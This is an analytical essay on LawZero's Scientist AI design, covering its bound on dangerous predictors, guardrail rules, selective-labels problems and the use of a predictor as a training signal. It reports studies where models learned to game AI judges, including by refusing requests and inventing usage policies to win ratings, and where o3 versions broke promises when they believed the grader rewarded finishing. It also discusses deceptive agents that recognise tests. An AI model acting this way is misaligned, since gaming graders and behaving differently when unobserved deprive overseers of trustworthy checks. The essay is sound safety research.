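A predictor can pick up goals by imitating human writing, even if it contains no hidden planner. Bengio attributes some of the unwanted goals of current language models to imitation, and points out that self-preservation and control over one's circumstances are pervasive themes in human writing. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* cites a finding by Anthropic that training models on text that mentions undesirable behaviour makes them more likely to behave that way.

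LawZero addresses this with contextualised data, which separate "someone wrote X" from "X is true". It concludes that the predictor never learns to imitate the goals and deceptions in human writing. This is slightly overstated, because a predictor has to model a fraudster to estimate how likely the fraudster is to write a certain sentence. The design should keep that model out of the predictor's answers about what is true, but developers would have to test whether it does.

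### How LawZero bounds the probability of a dangerous predictor

Bengio and colleagues try to cover both inner optimisers and copied goals by asking how often training would produce a predictor that behaves dangerously for any reason. They start with a specified harmful event, such as people losing the ability to shut the system down, and the amount of extra risk developers will accept. They call a predictor dangerous if using it behind the guardrail raises the log-odds of that event by more than that amount, compared with releasing no answers.

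They then sort all possible predictors into narrow bands by training loss, so the predictors in each band are about equally far from the posterior. Two quantities describe what happens within the bands.

- **R_shell** is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, when the network's weights are random.
- **C_bad** is the largest factor by which training raises the dangerous share within any band, at any step.

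The bound says that the probability of ending up with a dangerous predictor is at most C_bad × R_shell. To prove it, split the probability by band:

P(dangerous) = Σ P(dangerous | band) × P(band).

Within each band, the dangerous share began at R_shell or less, and training multiplied it by C_bad at most. Therefore

P(dangerous) ≤ Σ C_bad × R_shell × P(band) = C_bad × R_shell,

because the probabilities of the bands add up to 1.

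For example, suppose one in a million predictors is dangerous in the worst band and training can raise the dangerous share in a band fiftyfold. The probability of a dangerous predictor is then at most 1 in 20,000. If training could raise the share a millionfold, the bound would be 1, which is useless to developers because no probability exceeds 1.

The paper acknowledges that its result follows by algebra from the assumption that training increases the dangerous share only to a limited extent. The substantive claim is that both numbers are small. LawZero has described the chance of training a dangerous system as "extremely small" under the stated conditions, but nobody has measured either number. Consequence-invariant training is a reason to expect a modest C_bad, because no training signal points towards dangerous predictors. Training could still favour them by accident if they shared some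 feature that it rewards.

The bound also measures harm using the posterior's own estimates. It therefore covers a network that departs from the posterior, as a deceptive inner optimiser would, but not a posterior dominated by a simulation hypothesis. Bengio and colleagues separately assume that an exact posterior, used behind the guardrail, would be safe over the whole period of use. Checking each answer doesn't guarantee this, because many small risks can add up.

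Readers who doubt the assumption about C_bad can still rely on a simpler result in the paper. If training eventually brings the predictor arbitrarily close to the posterior, and the exact posterior is safe, then the predictor becomes safe too. The bound adds protection before that point, when a partly trained predictor might already be dangerous.

### Ten thousand errors or one flaw

The argument for a small R_shell is that serious harm needs many matching errors. Bengio and colleagues illustrate this with a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. To do severe harm to 100 healthy users, the chatbot might need to get 100 harmful messages to each of them past the guardrail, which makes 10,000 wrong judgements. If 1 in 100 predictors in a band makes any particular one of these errors, and the errors are independent, the share that makes all of them is

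0.01^10,000 = 10^−20,000.

According to the paper, 1 in 100 is only an illustrative figure, and the theorem doesn't assume independence. R_shell is the actual share of predictors that make the whole pattern of errors, whatever causes it.

In the 2025 talk, Bengio made a similar point using Go. If about one move in a hundred is good and a game takes about a hundred moves, random play finds a winning sequence with probability 10^−200. But a strong Go program uses the same search and the same evaluation of positions to choose every move, rather than finding each one by a separate stroke of luck.

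A guardrail's errors could also have a common cause. Suppose 1 in 10,000 predictors in a band has a flaw that makes it underrate slow psychological harm. Each of those predictors could misjudge all 10,000 messages, so the relevant figure is the chance that a predictor has the flaw. The next table shows how much a common cause matters if training can raise the dangerous share a hundredfold.

| How the errors arise | Share of dangerous predictors | Bound if C_bad = 100 |
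|---|---|---|
| 10,000 independent errors, each 1 in 100 | 10^−20,000 | 10^−19,998 |
| All errors about one user go together, each user 1 in 100 | 10^−200 | 10^−198 |
| One flaw causes every error, 1 in 10,000 | 10^−4 | 1 in 100 |

The flaw could be a blind spot rather than a goal, if the chatbot exploited it. Bengio and colleagues count a systematic misunderstanding that lets harm through as dangerous. A goal could also be the common cause of the misreports, since an agent that wants the harm to happen has the same reason to misreport every message.

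An appendix to the paper gives a more general argument from geometry. The simplest version assumes that a predictor's errors point in a random direction in a space with one dimension for each question. If there are a million questions and 10,000 of them bear on the harm, then on average 1 per cent of the total squared error falls on those 10,000. By the paper's formula, the chance that 2 per cent or more falls there is below 10^−849.

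However, trained networks reuse the same internal features for many questions, so their errors are not in random directions and tend to be correlated. According to the appendix, the estimate can collapse if the harmful errors lie in directions that training barely penalises.

LawZero can reasonably reply that a flaw affecting 10,000 answers should be easier to detect in training than a single mistake, and that its design sets a minimum weight for safety questions in training. But the penalty may still be small. Suppose safety questions make up 1 per cent of training, and the flawed predictor puts the risk at 0.1 per cent on each of them when the posterior probability is 2 per cent. If training penalises the squared gap, the flaw adds 0.019² × 0.01, or less than four millionths, to the average loss. Ordinary errors on other questions could easily hide that. Developers can give safety questions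 more weight, but only if they have thought of the kind of question that would expose the flaw.

### Broad misbehaviour with a simple cause

Experiments on language models suggest that a single change can affect answers on many subjects. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow bad habit, such as writing insecure code, begins to misbehave on unrelated tasks. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reproduced the effect by fine-tuning Meta's Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial data. The rate of misaligned answers rose from 0 to 40.7 per cent, and the model's score on an honesty test fell from 56.3 to 46.2 per cent.

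Very small changes to a network are enough to produce this effect. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports that researchers have found it in several model families, even when they changed the network only through a single rank-1 adapter, which is about the simplest possible adjustment to a layer's weights.

The most direct evidence for a common cause comes from *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), which identified a set of directions in a model's internal activity that correspond to a persona, or character. Ordinary fine-tuning on the narrow data made 27.7 per cent of the model's answers broadly misaligned. Removing those directions from the model's activity throughout fine-tuning reduced this to zero and made the answers more coherent. Adding them to the original model, without any fine-tuning, produced broad misalignment, and adding them more strongly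 produced more of it.

The directions the experimenters removed overlapped with the model's usual assistant character, so they also checked whether they had merely damaged that character. When they repeated the experiment with the overlap taken out, the misalignment rate was still zero. In that model, then, one internal feature was both necessary and sufficient for misbehaviour across many subjects.

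Other results suggest a more complicated picture. In the Llama experiment, adding a direction associated with honesty raised the honesty score to between 74.6 and 79.4 per cent, well above its original level. Yet 20.8 to 24.2 per cent of answers were still misaligned, so no single mechanism controlled both dishonesty and the other misbehaviour. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* reports that the reason narrow training spreads so widely is still in dispute. It adds that measured rates shift substantially when researchers score the same answers with a different judge or threshold, and that the usual measure can confuse misalignment with a general loss of ability. These measurement problems do not easily explain a drop from 27.7 per cent to zero, especially when coherence improves.

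### How far this carries over to LawZero's predictor

These experiments show that the independent-errors calculation doesn't hold for neural networks in general. They don't show that LawZero's Scientist AI would contain the same kind of flaw, because it would be trained differently. The language models had already learned to speak as many kinds of people before the experimenters trained them on examples of bad behaviour. The Scientist AI would start from random weights, and nothing in its training would reward it for speaking as anyone.

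The difference in starting point may matter less than it appears to. A predictor that forecasts what criminals will do needs internal features that represent criminals, just as the language models had a persona to draw on. In a language model, such features can shape the output directly, because the output is somebody's words. In the Scientist AI, they should affect answers about what a criminal would write or do, but not answers about whether a message is harmful. If they affected both, that would be the sort of shared flaw that makes R_shell large.

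The more important difference is that the emergent misalignment experiments used bad examples, which pushed a network towards a harmful feature, while the bound concerns networks that receive no such push. The experiments are therefore better evidence of how a dangerous pattern could be organised than of how often it would appear. They apply more directly to any early LawZero products that start from existing language models.

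Once a predictor exists, researchers could test whether copied goals leak into its factual answers. They could find the directions in its activity that represent a deceptive person, strengthen them, and see whether its answers about harm change. If only its answers about what people say changed, that would support LawZero's claim that contextualised data prevent the leak.

### Searching for dangerous predictors at equal loss

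Bengio and colleagues propose an experiment that could prove them wrong. Developers would train many predictors from different random starting points, group them into narrow bands by loss, and have adversarial testers look for dangerous ones in each band. Finding many in one band would refute the claim that R_shell is small. Developers would also check whether features that the training algorithm responds to, such as the slope or curvature of the loss, distinguish the dangerous predictors in a band from the rest. If they do, training may be able to concentrate on the dangerous predictors by accident, and C_bad could be large.

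The July 2026 paper leaves the detailed protocols to future work, and LawZero's research page lists no results from such a search. In the closest existing experiment, *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026), Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues looked for safer models rather than dangerous ones. They varied the learning schedule while fine-tuning a language model on one narrow dataset, hoping to find runs that fitted the data equally well but stayed better aligned on other subjects. They found no strong examples. In that setting, at least, networks with similar loss also behaved similarly on other subjects. The researchers could also use a model's internal activity before fine-tuning to predict how well aligned it would be on particular questions afterwards, which suggests that the starting network strongly influences the result.

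If predictors with equal loss nearly always behave alike, a developer such as LawZero that found one safe predictor could be more confident that the next would be safe. But a flaw in one might also appear in nearly all the others.

If developers train n predictors independently and none is dangerous, they can be 95 per cent confident only that the true rate of dangerous predictors is below about 3/n. Ruling out a flaw that occurs in 1 of every 10,000 predictors would take about 30,000 training runs, which is realistic only for small networks. Measuring R_shell is harder still because it concerns networks with random weights. Almost none of those have a low loss, so sampling them would reveal very little about the loss bands where trained predictors end up. Bengio and colleagues suggest borrowing methods from statistical physics that explore networks at a chosen level of loss.

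Testers would also need to know how good they are at finding dangerous predictors. They could train a few small predictors with a planted flaw, mix them with ordinary ones of equal loss, and count how many of the flawed ones they find.

### Telling a predictor that people will follow its answer

Hubinger and colleagues suggest a test that needs only one predictor. Testers tell it that they will try to do whatever it predicts, then ask a complicated question, such as which experiment they will run next and what the result will be. They then repeat the question, but say they will ignore the answer. A predictor that tries to use its influence to make its answers accurate should favour simple experiments with predictable results, and do so more strongly when it expects the testers to follow its answer.

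An honest predictor's answers may also differ between the two conditions. The correct forecast for the project is 0.2 if the backers ignore the forecast and 1/3 if they react to it. Testers therefore need questions with many equally honest answers.

Suppose a laboratory has to choose between tossing a coin and dropping a ball, and normally tosses the coin 70 per cent of the time. If it will ignore the forecast, the correct probability of a coin toss is 0.7. If it promises to toss the coin with whatever probability the predictor publishes, every answer from 0 to 1 is self-fulfilling. A predictor that must also forecast the result of the experiment can then guarantee a perfect score by publishing 0, because the ball always falls. If the predictor moves to 0 only when the laboratory promises to follow it, it is steering the laboratory towards the easier question. If it stays near 0.7 in both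 conditions, it shows no sign of doing this.

This test would reveal a predictor that aims for a better score, but an inner optimiser might have a different goal. To look for other goals, testers could again swap the consequences of two equally accurate answers, for instance by changing which of two experiments would bring the predictor more computing power. If the predictor consistently favoured whichever experiment brought more, that would be evidence of a goal that its training did not reward. Language models need a further control, since a model might favour easy experiments only because the people it imitates would. Hubinger and colleagues recommend comparing the model's answers with people's.

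They propose the followed-or-ignored comparison but report no results for it. For initial results on signs of agency in general, they cite a 2022 paper that used language models to write the test questions. They also warn that no test of this kind can rule out a deceptive agent, which could recognise the test and answer as an honest predictor would. Such tests might catch an earlier stage, when a predictor has begun to favour some outcomes but does not yet hide this. Testers would therefore have to repeat them throughout training and keep the questions out of the training data.

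## What changes when the predictor is both gatekeeper and training signal

Even a predictor that passed every test for hidden goals would be only one part of a larger system. A company might use it to approve or block the actions of AI agents, rate those agents' plans during training, and help decide which AI system to build next. The agents may have goals, and the company certainly does. So people who agree that a predictor can stay free of goals may still disagree about whether that is enough.

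LawZero plans to keep any goals in readable code and have the predictor check the output. This plan is weaker if LawZero also trains agents on the predictor's verdicts, because the verdicts then help shape the agents' aims, which are in their weights, where an auditor can't simply read them.

Bengio traces some of current models' unwanted goals to training for approval, including approval from AI systems that predict human raters. A company that rewards agents when the predictor estimates low harm does something similar, with what it hopes is a better judge. Consequence-invariant training restricts how developers train the predictor, but not how they use it to train other systems.

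### How the guardrail decides

LawZero's guardrail compares the predicted chance of harm if the scaffold releases an answer with the chance if it withholds it. It blocks the answer if releasing it would raise the predicted log-odds of harm by at least a set threshold. In their 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues leave it to the designers to describe the harm in words, such as people losing the ability to shut the system down. Both estimates account for the context, which can include earlier answers. A release that lowers the risk is treated as no change.

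When the guardrail checks an agent's action instead of a forecast, releasing means allowing the action, and withholding means using a safer default.

Because the rule uses log-odds, it limits how much a release can multiply the odds of harm. A threshold of 0.5 allows any release that multiplies them by less than about 1.65.

| Chance of harm if withheld | Highest chance the rule allows after release |
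|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 1.65 in a million |
| 1% | 1.6% |
| 50% | 62% |

The rule is strict about rare harms but lenient about likely ones. In the last row, a single release can add 12 percentage points to the risk. A fixed cut-off of one in a thousand has a different flaw, because it would block a system with a 1 per cent risk even if that system replaced one with a 2 per cent risk. LawZero's rule would allow the replacement, because the risk of withholding it includes the risk from the old system.

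### When acceptable releases add up

Suppose the chance of harm starts at one in a thousand and each release raises the log-odds by 0.4, just under the guardrail's threshold. If the increases add together, the chance is about 5 per cent after ten releases and 75 per cent after twenty. Every release passes the guardrail, because the increase is measured from the risk just before that release.

Bengio and colleagues suggest limiting the extra harm over the whole period of use by dividing an overall risk budget among the releases. A budget of 0.5 spread over 1,000 releases leaves 0.0005 for each. At a risk of 1 per cent, the predictor would have to detect a rise to 1.0005 per cent, and its ordinary errors would probably be much larger than that rise. Resetting the budget for each new conversation or project would be more practical, but the total could grow without limit. The paper leaves the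 choice between such schemes to future work.

The problem is worst when the predictor's answers are a training signal. An agent might learn from a million ratings that together shape everything it does, though none of them noticeably changes the risk by itself. A guardrail that checked the ratings one at a time would release them all. It would make more sense to compare training the agent on the whole set with not training it at all, but that comparison is much harder because it concerns an agent that doesn't exist yet.

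### When silence is dangerous

LawZero's safety case measures harm relative to a system that never answers, so a silent system counts as safe by definition. Suppose engineers ask whether a dam will hold, and will evacuate the valley below only if they are told it will fail. A false reassurance leads to the same result as silence, so it adds nothing to the measured risk and the guardrail releases it.

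Stopping an action partway can also be worse than finishing it. An agent moving a hospital's patient records to a new system shouldn't stop when only half have been moved. An agent's designers would have to specify a conservative default for each kind of task, and Bengio and colleagues give no general method for choosing one.

People can draw conclusions from silence, too. If depositors know that the scaffold withholds answers that might start a bank run, they will be alarmed when it withholds an answer about their bank. The predictor can account for this when it estimates the harm from withholding, but the scaffold may then have no safe option.

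### Rejected projects leave no results

A bank learns whether a borrower repays only if it makes the loan, and an employer learns how well a candidate works only after hiring them. These are standard examples of the selective labels problem, which *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (Wei, 2020) describes as common to many decisions about people. A gatekeeper for AI systems would also face this problem.

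Suppose developers submit 1,000 systems a year to a regulator, 600 with a familiar design and 400 with a new one. One per cent of each kind would do serious harm. The predictor is right about the familiar design but puts the risk of the new one at 10 per cent, and the regulator blocks any system with a predicted risk above 5 per cent. About 6 of the 600 approved systems do harm each year, as forecast. After ten years, the predictor has an excellent record on 6,000 approved systems. The regulator has also blocked 4,000 others, about 3,960 of which would have been harmless, but the record doesn't show this mistake because it covers only approved systems.

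Underestimating risk is the opposite mistake, and the harm it causes reveals it. If the new design's real risk were 10 per cent and the predictor put it at 1 per cent, the regulator would approve all 400 systems and about 40 would do serious harm. Developers could include those results in the next training run. Training only on the results of approved systems will therefore correct the predictor's underestimates of risk but not its overestimates.

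Retraining can push a gatekeeper's wrongly low predictions even lower. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) prove this in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, using an example where predictions don't affect outcomes. Nine in ten loan applicants belong to one group and the rest to another, and all of them would repay. The lender's model is so simple that raising one group's score lowers the other's. If the lender saw everyone's results, the best model would score both groups equally, and everyone would get a loan. But a lender that starts by favouring the small group sees repayments only from that group, and retraining on them pushes the large group's score as low as the model allows.

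Training agents on the predictor's ratings makes the mistake even harder to notice. The agents would learn to stop proposing the new design, so the regulator would have fewer blocked systems to reconsider.

### What it costs to find out

Results from approved systems can't show how many good ones the gatekeeper blocked. *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (2026) proves a version of this for software that shortlists items from a large collection. Checking a random sample of the excluded items can show roughly how many relevant ones the software left out, but checking only the shortlist can't.

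The regulator could therefore approve 20 of the 400 blocked systems at random each year, which would give it 40 results after two years. If the real risk were 10 per cent, the chance that none of them did harm would be about 1.5 per cent, so a clean record would be strong evidence against the forecast. But even if the real risk is only 1 per cent, there is a one in three chance that at least one of the 40 does serious harm. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the risk is below one in a thousand, the regulator would need about 3,000 approvals with no harm.

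The regulator could reduce the danger by sampling less evenly, giving blocked systems near the cut-off a higher chance of approval. *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (2025) shows that insurers that investigate only the claims they think most likely to be fraudulent may never learn what other frauds look like. It also examines a similar remedy, which is to pick claims at random but give suspicious ones a higher chance. If the regulator favored systems near the cut-off, it would learn most slowly about the designs that the predictor rates worst, where a mistake could be largest.

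Valdrighi and colleagues avoid some random approvals by working with the worst case. They assume a limit on how quickly risk can change between similar cases. For example, if an approved design has a 1 per cent risk and the risk can change by at most 2 percentage points per unit of difference, a blocked design three units away has a risk between 0 and 7 per cent. In a simulated lending market with 400 rounds of retraining, these ranges narrowed to an average width of 0.08, and the method stayed closer than competing methods to a model trained on every result. But the rate at which risk changes can't be learned from approved cases alone, so in one test the researchers estimated it from a small random sample of applicants.

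Statistical corrections for unrepresentative data are a less promising alternative. They usually give extra weight to approved cases that resemble blocked ones, and a strict cut-off may leave no such cases. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) argues that standard corrections often fail for selective labels. It proposes using cases on which experts decide consistently to help fill in the missing labels, which would be risky if the experts shared a blind spot.

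Audits take much less work when an expert can spot an error by looking. *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which an expert reviews every decision in which the AI system has low confidence, plus a random few of the rest. If the random checks cover one confident decision in twenty, each error found counts as twenty, and the method then sends more decisions to the expert. The researchers tested three versions on language models' responses to harmful requests, with GPT-5.4 as the automated judge. The share of errors that escaped review stayed close to the chosen limit, although two versions slightly exceeded it on a dataset that includes attacks designed to fool automated judges.

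Learning from so few checks is slow. Under the guarantee for their most efficient method, halving the error takes about eight times as many decisions, rather than the four times usual in statistics. The method also assumes that the expert is always right. Experts can often recognize a harmful response by reading it, but they can't inspect an unbuilt AI system to find out whether it would do harm in its first year.

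### Training a system to earn good verdicts

A predictor that is right about almost everything can still be a poor training signal, because training pushes a model toward the predictor's mistakes. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example in which a model has three possible answers to a prompt.

| Answer | How often the model gives it before training | True acceptability | Score |
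|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| B | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| C | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

The score combines true acceptability with an irrelevant feature that is strongest in answer C. Before training, the model almost always answers A or B, and the score correctly ranks A above B, so a check on typical answers would find little wrong. Average acceptability at this stage is 0.74. If training maximises the score, the model always answers C and acceptability falls to 0.4.

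Choosing plans by a predictor's ratings can favour the plans it rates wrongly. Suppose one plan in a thousand is disastrous but gets a better safety rating than any safe plan. A single draft has a 0.1 per cent chance of being one of these. If an agent drafts 1,000 plans and submits the one with the best rating, the chance that it submits a disastrous plan rises to 63 per cent, and with 5,000 drafts it is over 99 per cent, even though the predictor's error rate hasn't changed. Reinforcement learning on the ratings also changes the agent, making it more likely to produce whatever earned good ratings. The agent may keep doing so in new situations, so it can acquire bad goals even if the predictor has no goals of its own.

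This pressure weakens LawZero's argument that dangerous predictors are rare. In the mental-health chatbot example, severe harm required 10,000 wrong judgements, which a predictor with scattered errors would almost never make. But suppose the chatbot can try 500 wordings of each harmful message, and the guardrail wrongly passes one wording in a hundred. If these errors are independent, the chance that at least one wording gets through is over 99 per cent for each message. The errors don't need a common cause inside the predictor, because the chatbot finds them one at a time. The formal argument sets aside questions written to trick the predictor, but an agent trained on the predictor's verdicts could learn to produce such questions without anyone intending it.

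The definition of harm would come under the same pressure. Bengio and colleagues write that a definition able to withstand optimisation would "arguably already solve the alignment problem". They say they don't need one because their definition affects only the guardrail and their analysis. If harm estimates also trained an agent, the definition would affect the agent too, and that reason would no longer hold.

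### What happened when models trained against AI judges

Researchers first measured the effect with reward models, networks trained to predict which answers people prefer. *The Veto Variable* (2026) recounts the best-known early results, published by Gao, Schulman and Hilton in 2023. As they optimised a system harder against a reward model, the system's score kept rising, but its true quality peaked and then fell. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), formulas could predict how this gap grew. They measured true quality with a fixed reward model standing in for people, a limitation that many later studies share.

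*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) derives a formula that also includes the amount of preference data used to train the reward model. The formula explained 97 to 99 per cent of the variation in the paper's experiments, so developers might be able to estimate how much optimisation a reward model can withstand, at least under similar conditions.

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained small language-model judges to imitate a larger reference judge, gpt-oss-120b, and then trained other models to score well with the small judges. When the small judges scored answers without reasoning first, the models' scores from them rose while their scores from the reference judge began to fall.

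Models trained on the verdicts of judges that reasoned first also scored highly with the reference judge, but they did so by learning to refuse the request, invent a usage policy that it supposedly broke, and add an assessment praising the refusal. One small model, Llama-3.1-8B, used this strategy to beat Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90 per cent of the time on a creative-writing benchmark judged by GPT-4.1, although it had never trained against GPT-4.1. The strategy worked on the reference judge even though the researchers had added a rule to its instructions to guard against such tricks.

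A more accurate judge isn't necessarily better to train on. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) compared judges of short stories that reasoned before choosing with judges that chose without reasoning. The reasoning judges agreed more often with a reference judge on a fixed set of stories. Yet in seven of eight matched comparisons, the same reference judge gave higher ratings to writers trained with the judges that didn't reason. With one reasoning judge, the writer's rating rose to 803 and then fell to 501. By that point, a writer trained with an untrained judge of the same size had reached 542. The two kinds of judge also learned by different methods, so reasoning may not be the cause, and a limited follow-up with another reference judge was inconclusive. Still, the results give developers good reason not to assume that a predictor is safe to train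 on because it is accurate as a gatekeeper.

An optimiser can exploit a judge without breaking any rules. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes one that rewrote a prompt to wrap every explanation in boilerplate full of keywords the judge weighted heavily. The judge had agreed with human labels on 80 per cent of the 15 examples its developers used to tune it, but on only 51.9 per cent of the full set of 54. With enough attempts, an optimiser can likewise get harmful examples past a screen meant to keep them out of training data.

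### Learning to please the grader

A system trained on verdicts might also learn, more generally, to work out what its grader rewards. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested this on versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a reinforcement learning run without safety training. They trained two copies of each version on different sets of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. In the other, these preferences were reversed. They then gave the copies a coding task that they could finish only by breaking a promise.

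| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late version's honesty depended far more on what it believed the grader wanted than the early version's did. Across 14 coding tests, later versions sided more often with the grader over users or developers, while their preferences between other parties changed little. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained a different model, gpt-oss-120b, to cheat on tests, and the average effect of its beliefs about the grader rose from 33 to 86 percentage points.

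The researchers chose versions without safety training, so the figures don't apply to the o3 that customers used. They do show that ordinary reinforcement learning can strengthen this habit as a side effect. The study's definition of a grader includes monitors that check a system in use, so a predictor in both roles would be a grader in training and in use. An agent might behave well under such a predictor only because it had learned what the predictor approves, and it could then behave quite differently where it expected no check.

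### Do AI judges favour their own kind?

A predictor that helps choose its own successor may have to assess systems much like itself. *Understanding and Mitigating the Fragility of Self-Rewarding Optimization* (Zhu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) lists three systematic biases that earlier studies found in AI judges, among others: self-preference, a preference for longer answers, and sensitivity to the order of the options. Because of the risk of self-preference, Liu and colleagues avoided using a reference judge from the same model family as the judges they were training.

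This evidence is about judges of written answers, and there seems to be no direct test of whether a predictor underrates the danger of systems built like itself. It could do so without preferring those systems. If the predictor and the system it assesses learned from the same data, they may have the same gaps, and the predictor would struggle to detect mistakes it would make itself. Researchers could test this by asking predictors from several model families to rate the same systems, some with known faults, and checking whether each predictor misses more faults in its own family.

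### Conditions for using a predictor in both roles

The simplest precaution is to freeze the predictor while it trains an agent. Zhu and colleagues ran a related test on a language model that acts as its own judge and learns from the grades it gives. They corrupted some of the grades, then either froze the judge or let it change with the model. When 72 per cent of the initial grades matched those of a reference judge, answer quality fell a further 12.8 points after the first update with a changing judge and 0.1 points with a frozen one. When only 17 per cent matched, the further falls were 48.8 and 6.0 points.

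Freezing therefore stopped most of the errors from compounding, at least over the three rounds of the experiment. But an agent can still exploit errors the frozen predictor already makes, as models learned to do with the unchanging judges in Liu and colleagues' and Raychev and colleagues' experiments. A frozen predictor also becomes less reliable as agents produce plans unlike those in its data. Training a new predictor on later results would bring in many plans shaped to score well with the old one, and would raise the earlier problem of selection across generations.

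Developers could also train agents with one predictor and check their plans with another. Suppose each predictor wrongly approves one plan in a thousand. If their mistakes are independent, the second will approve only one in a thousand of the plans that the first wrongly approves, but if they share half their mistakes, it will approve at least half. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues suggested adding a guardrail based on another instance of the Scientist AI, but an identical copy would share every mistake. Liu and colleagues' results suggest that different models can share some mistakes too, since a trick learned from one judge also worked on GPT-4.1. Both GPT-4.1 and the reference judge behind that training came from OpenAI, so predictors with less in common might share fewer mistakes.

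Separation also fails if developers keep adjusting an agent until it passes the guard, because the guard then becomes a training signal too. If the guard wrongly passes one dangerous agent in a hundred, there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one of 100 independent attempts will pass. To prevent this, developers could limit the number of attempts and keep one predictor for a single final check. No one appears to have run an experiment that trains an agent with one harm predictor and guards it with another.

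As a third precaution, the predictor can withhold its rating when it's uncertain, so that agents don't earn rewards for plans it can't assess. Developers then have to decide how to treat unrated plans in training. If they count as neutral, an agent may prefer an unrated plan to one with a bad rating. If they count as dangerous, the agent will avoid anything unfamiliar, including better ideas.

Withholding also does not prevent confident mistakes. Raychev and colleagues used a limited form of withholding, discarding a comparison when swapping the order of the stories reversed the judge's choice, but the writer's rating still fell from 803 to 501. Gibbs and colleagues' tests are more encouraging, but they add random checks by an expert and involve a judge that screens responses rather than one that trains an agent.

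The last condition is that people, not the predictor, decide which successor to adopt. This stops a mistaken verdict from automatically putting a new system into use, but it does less to stop people from approving a bad successor because they trust the verdict.

How much people can check already matters in practice. Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that its model Claude had led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from under 1 per cent in February. The estimate relied on ratings from Anthropic's models. As the share grows, staff will see less of the work behind each new system directly, and they will probably rely more on AI verdicts for what they know about it.

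To catch a predictor's mistake about its successor, reviewers would need evidence that doesn't come through the predictor, such as results from random audits, and enough time to act on it. No one has tested whether they would catch the mistake even then. A company could test this by giving reviewers candidate successors with known faults and falsely reassuring ratings, and counting how many they reject.
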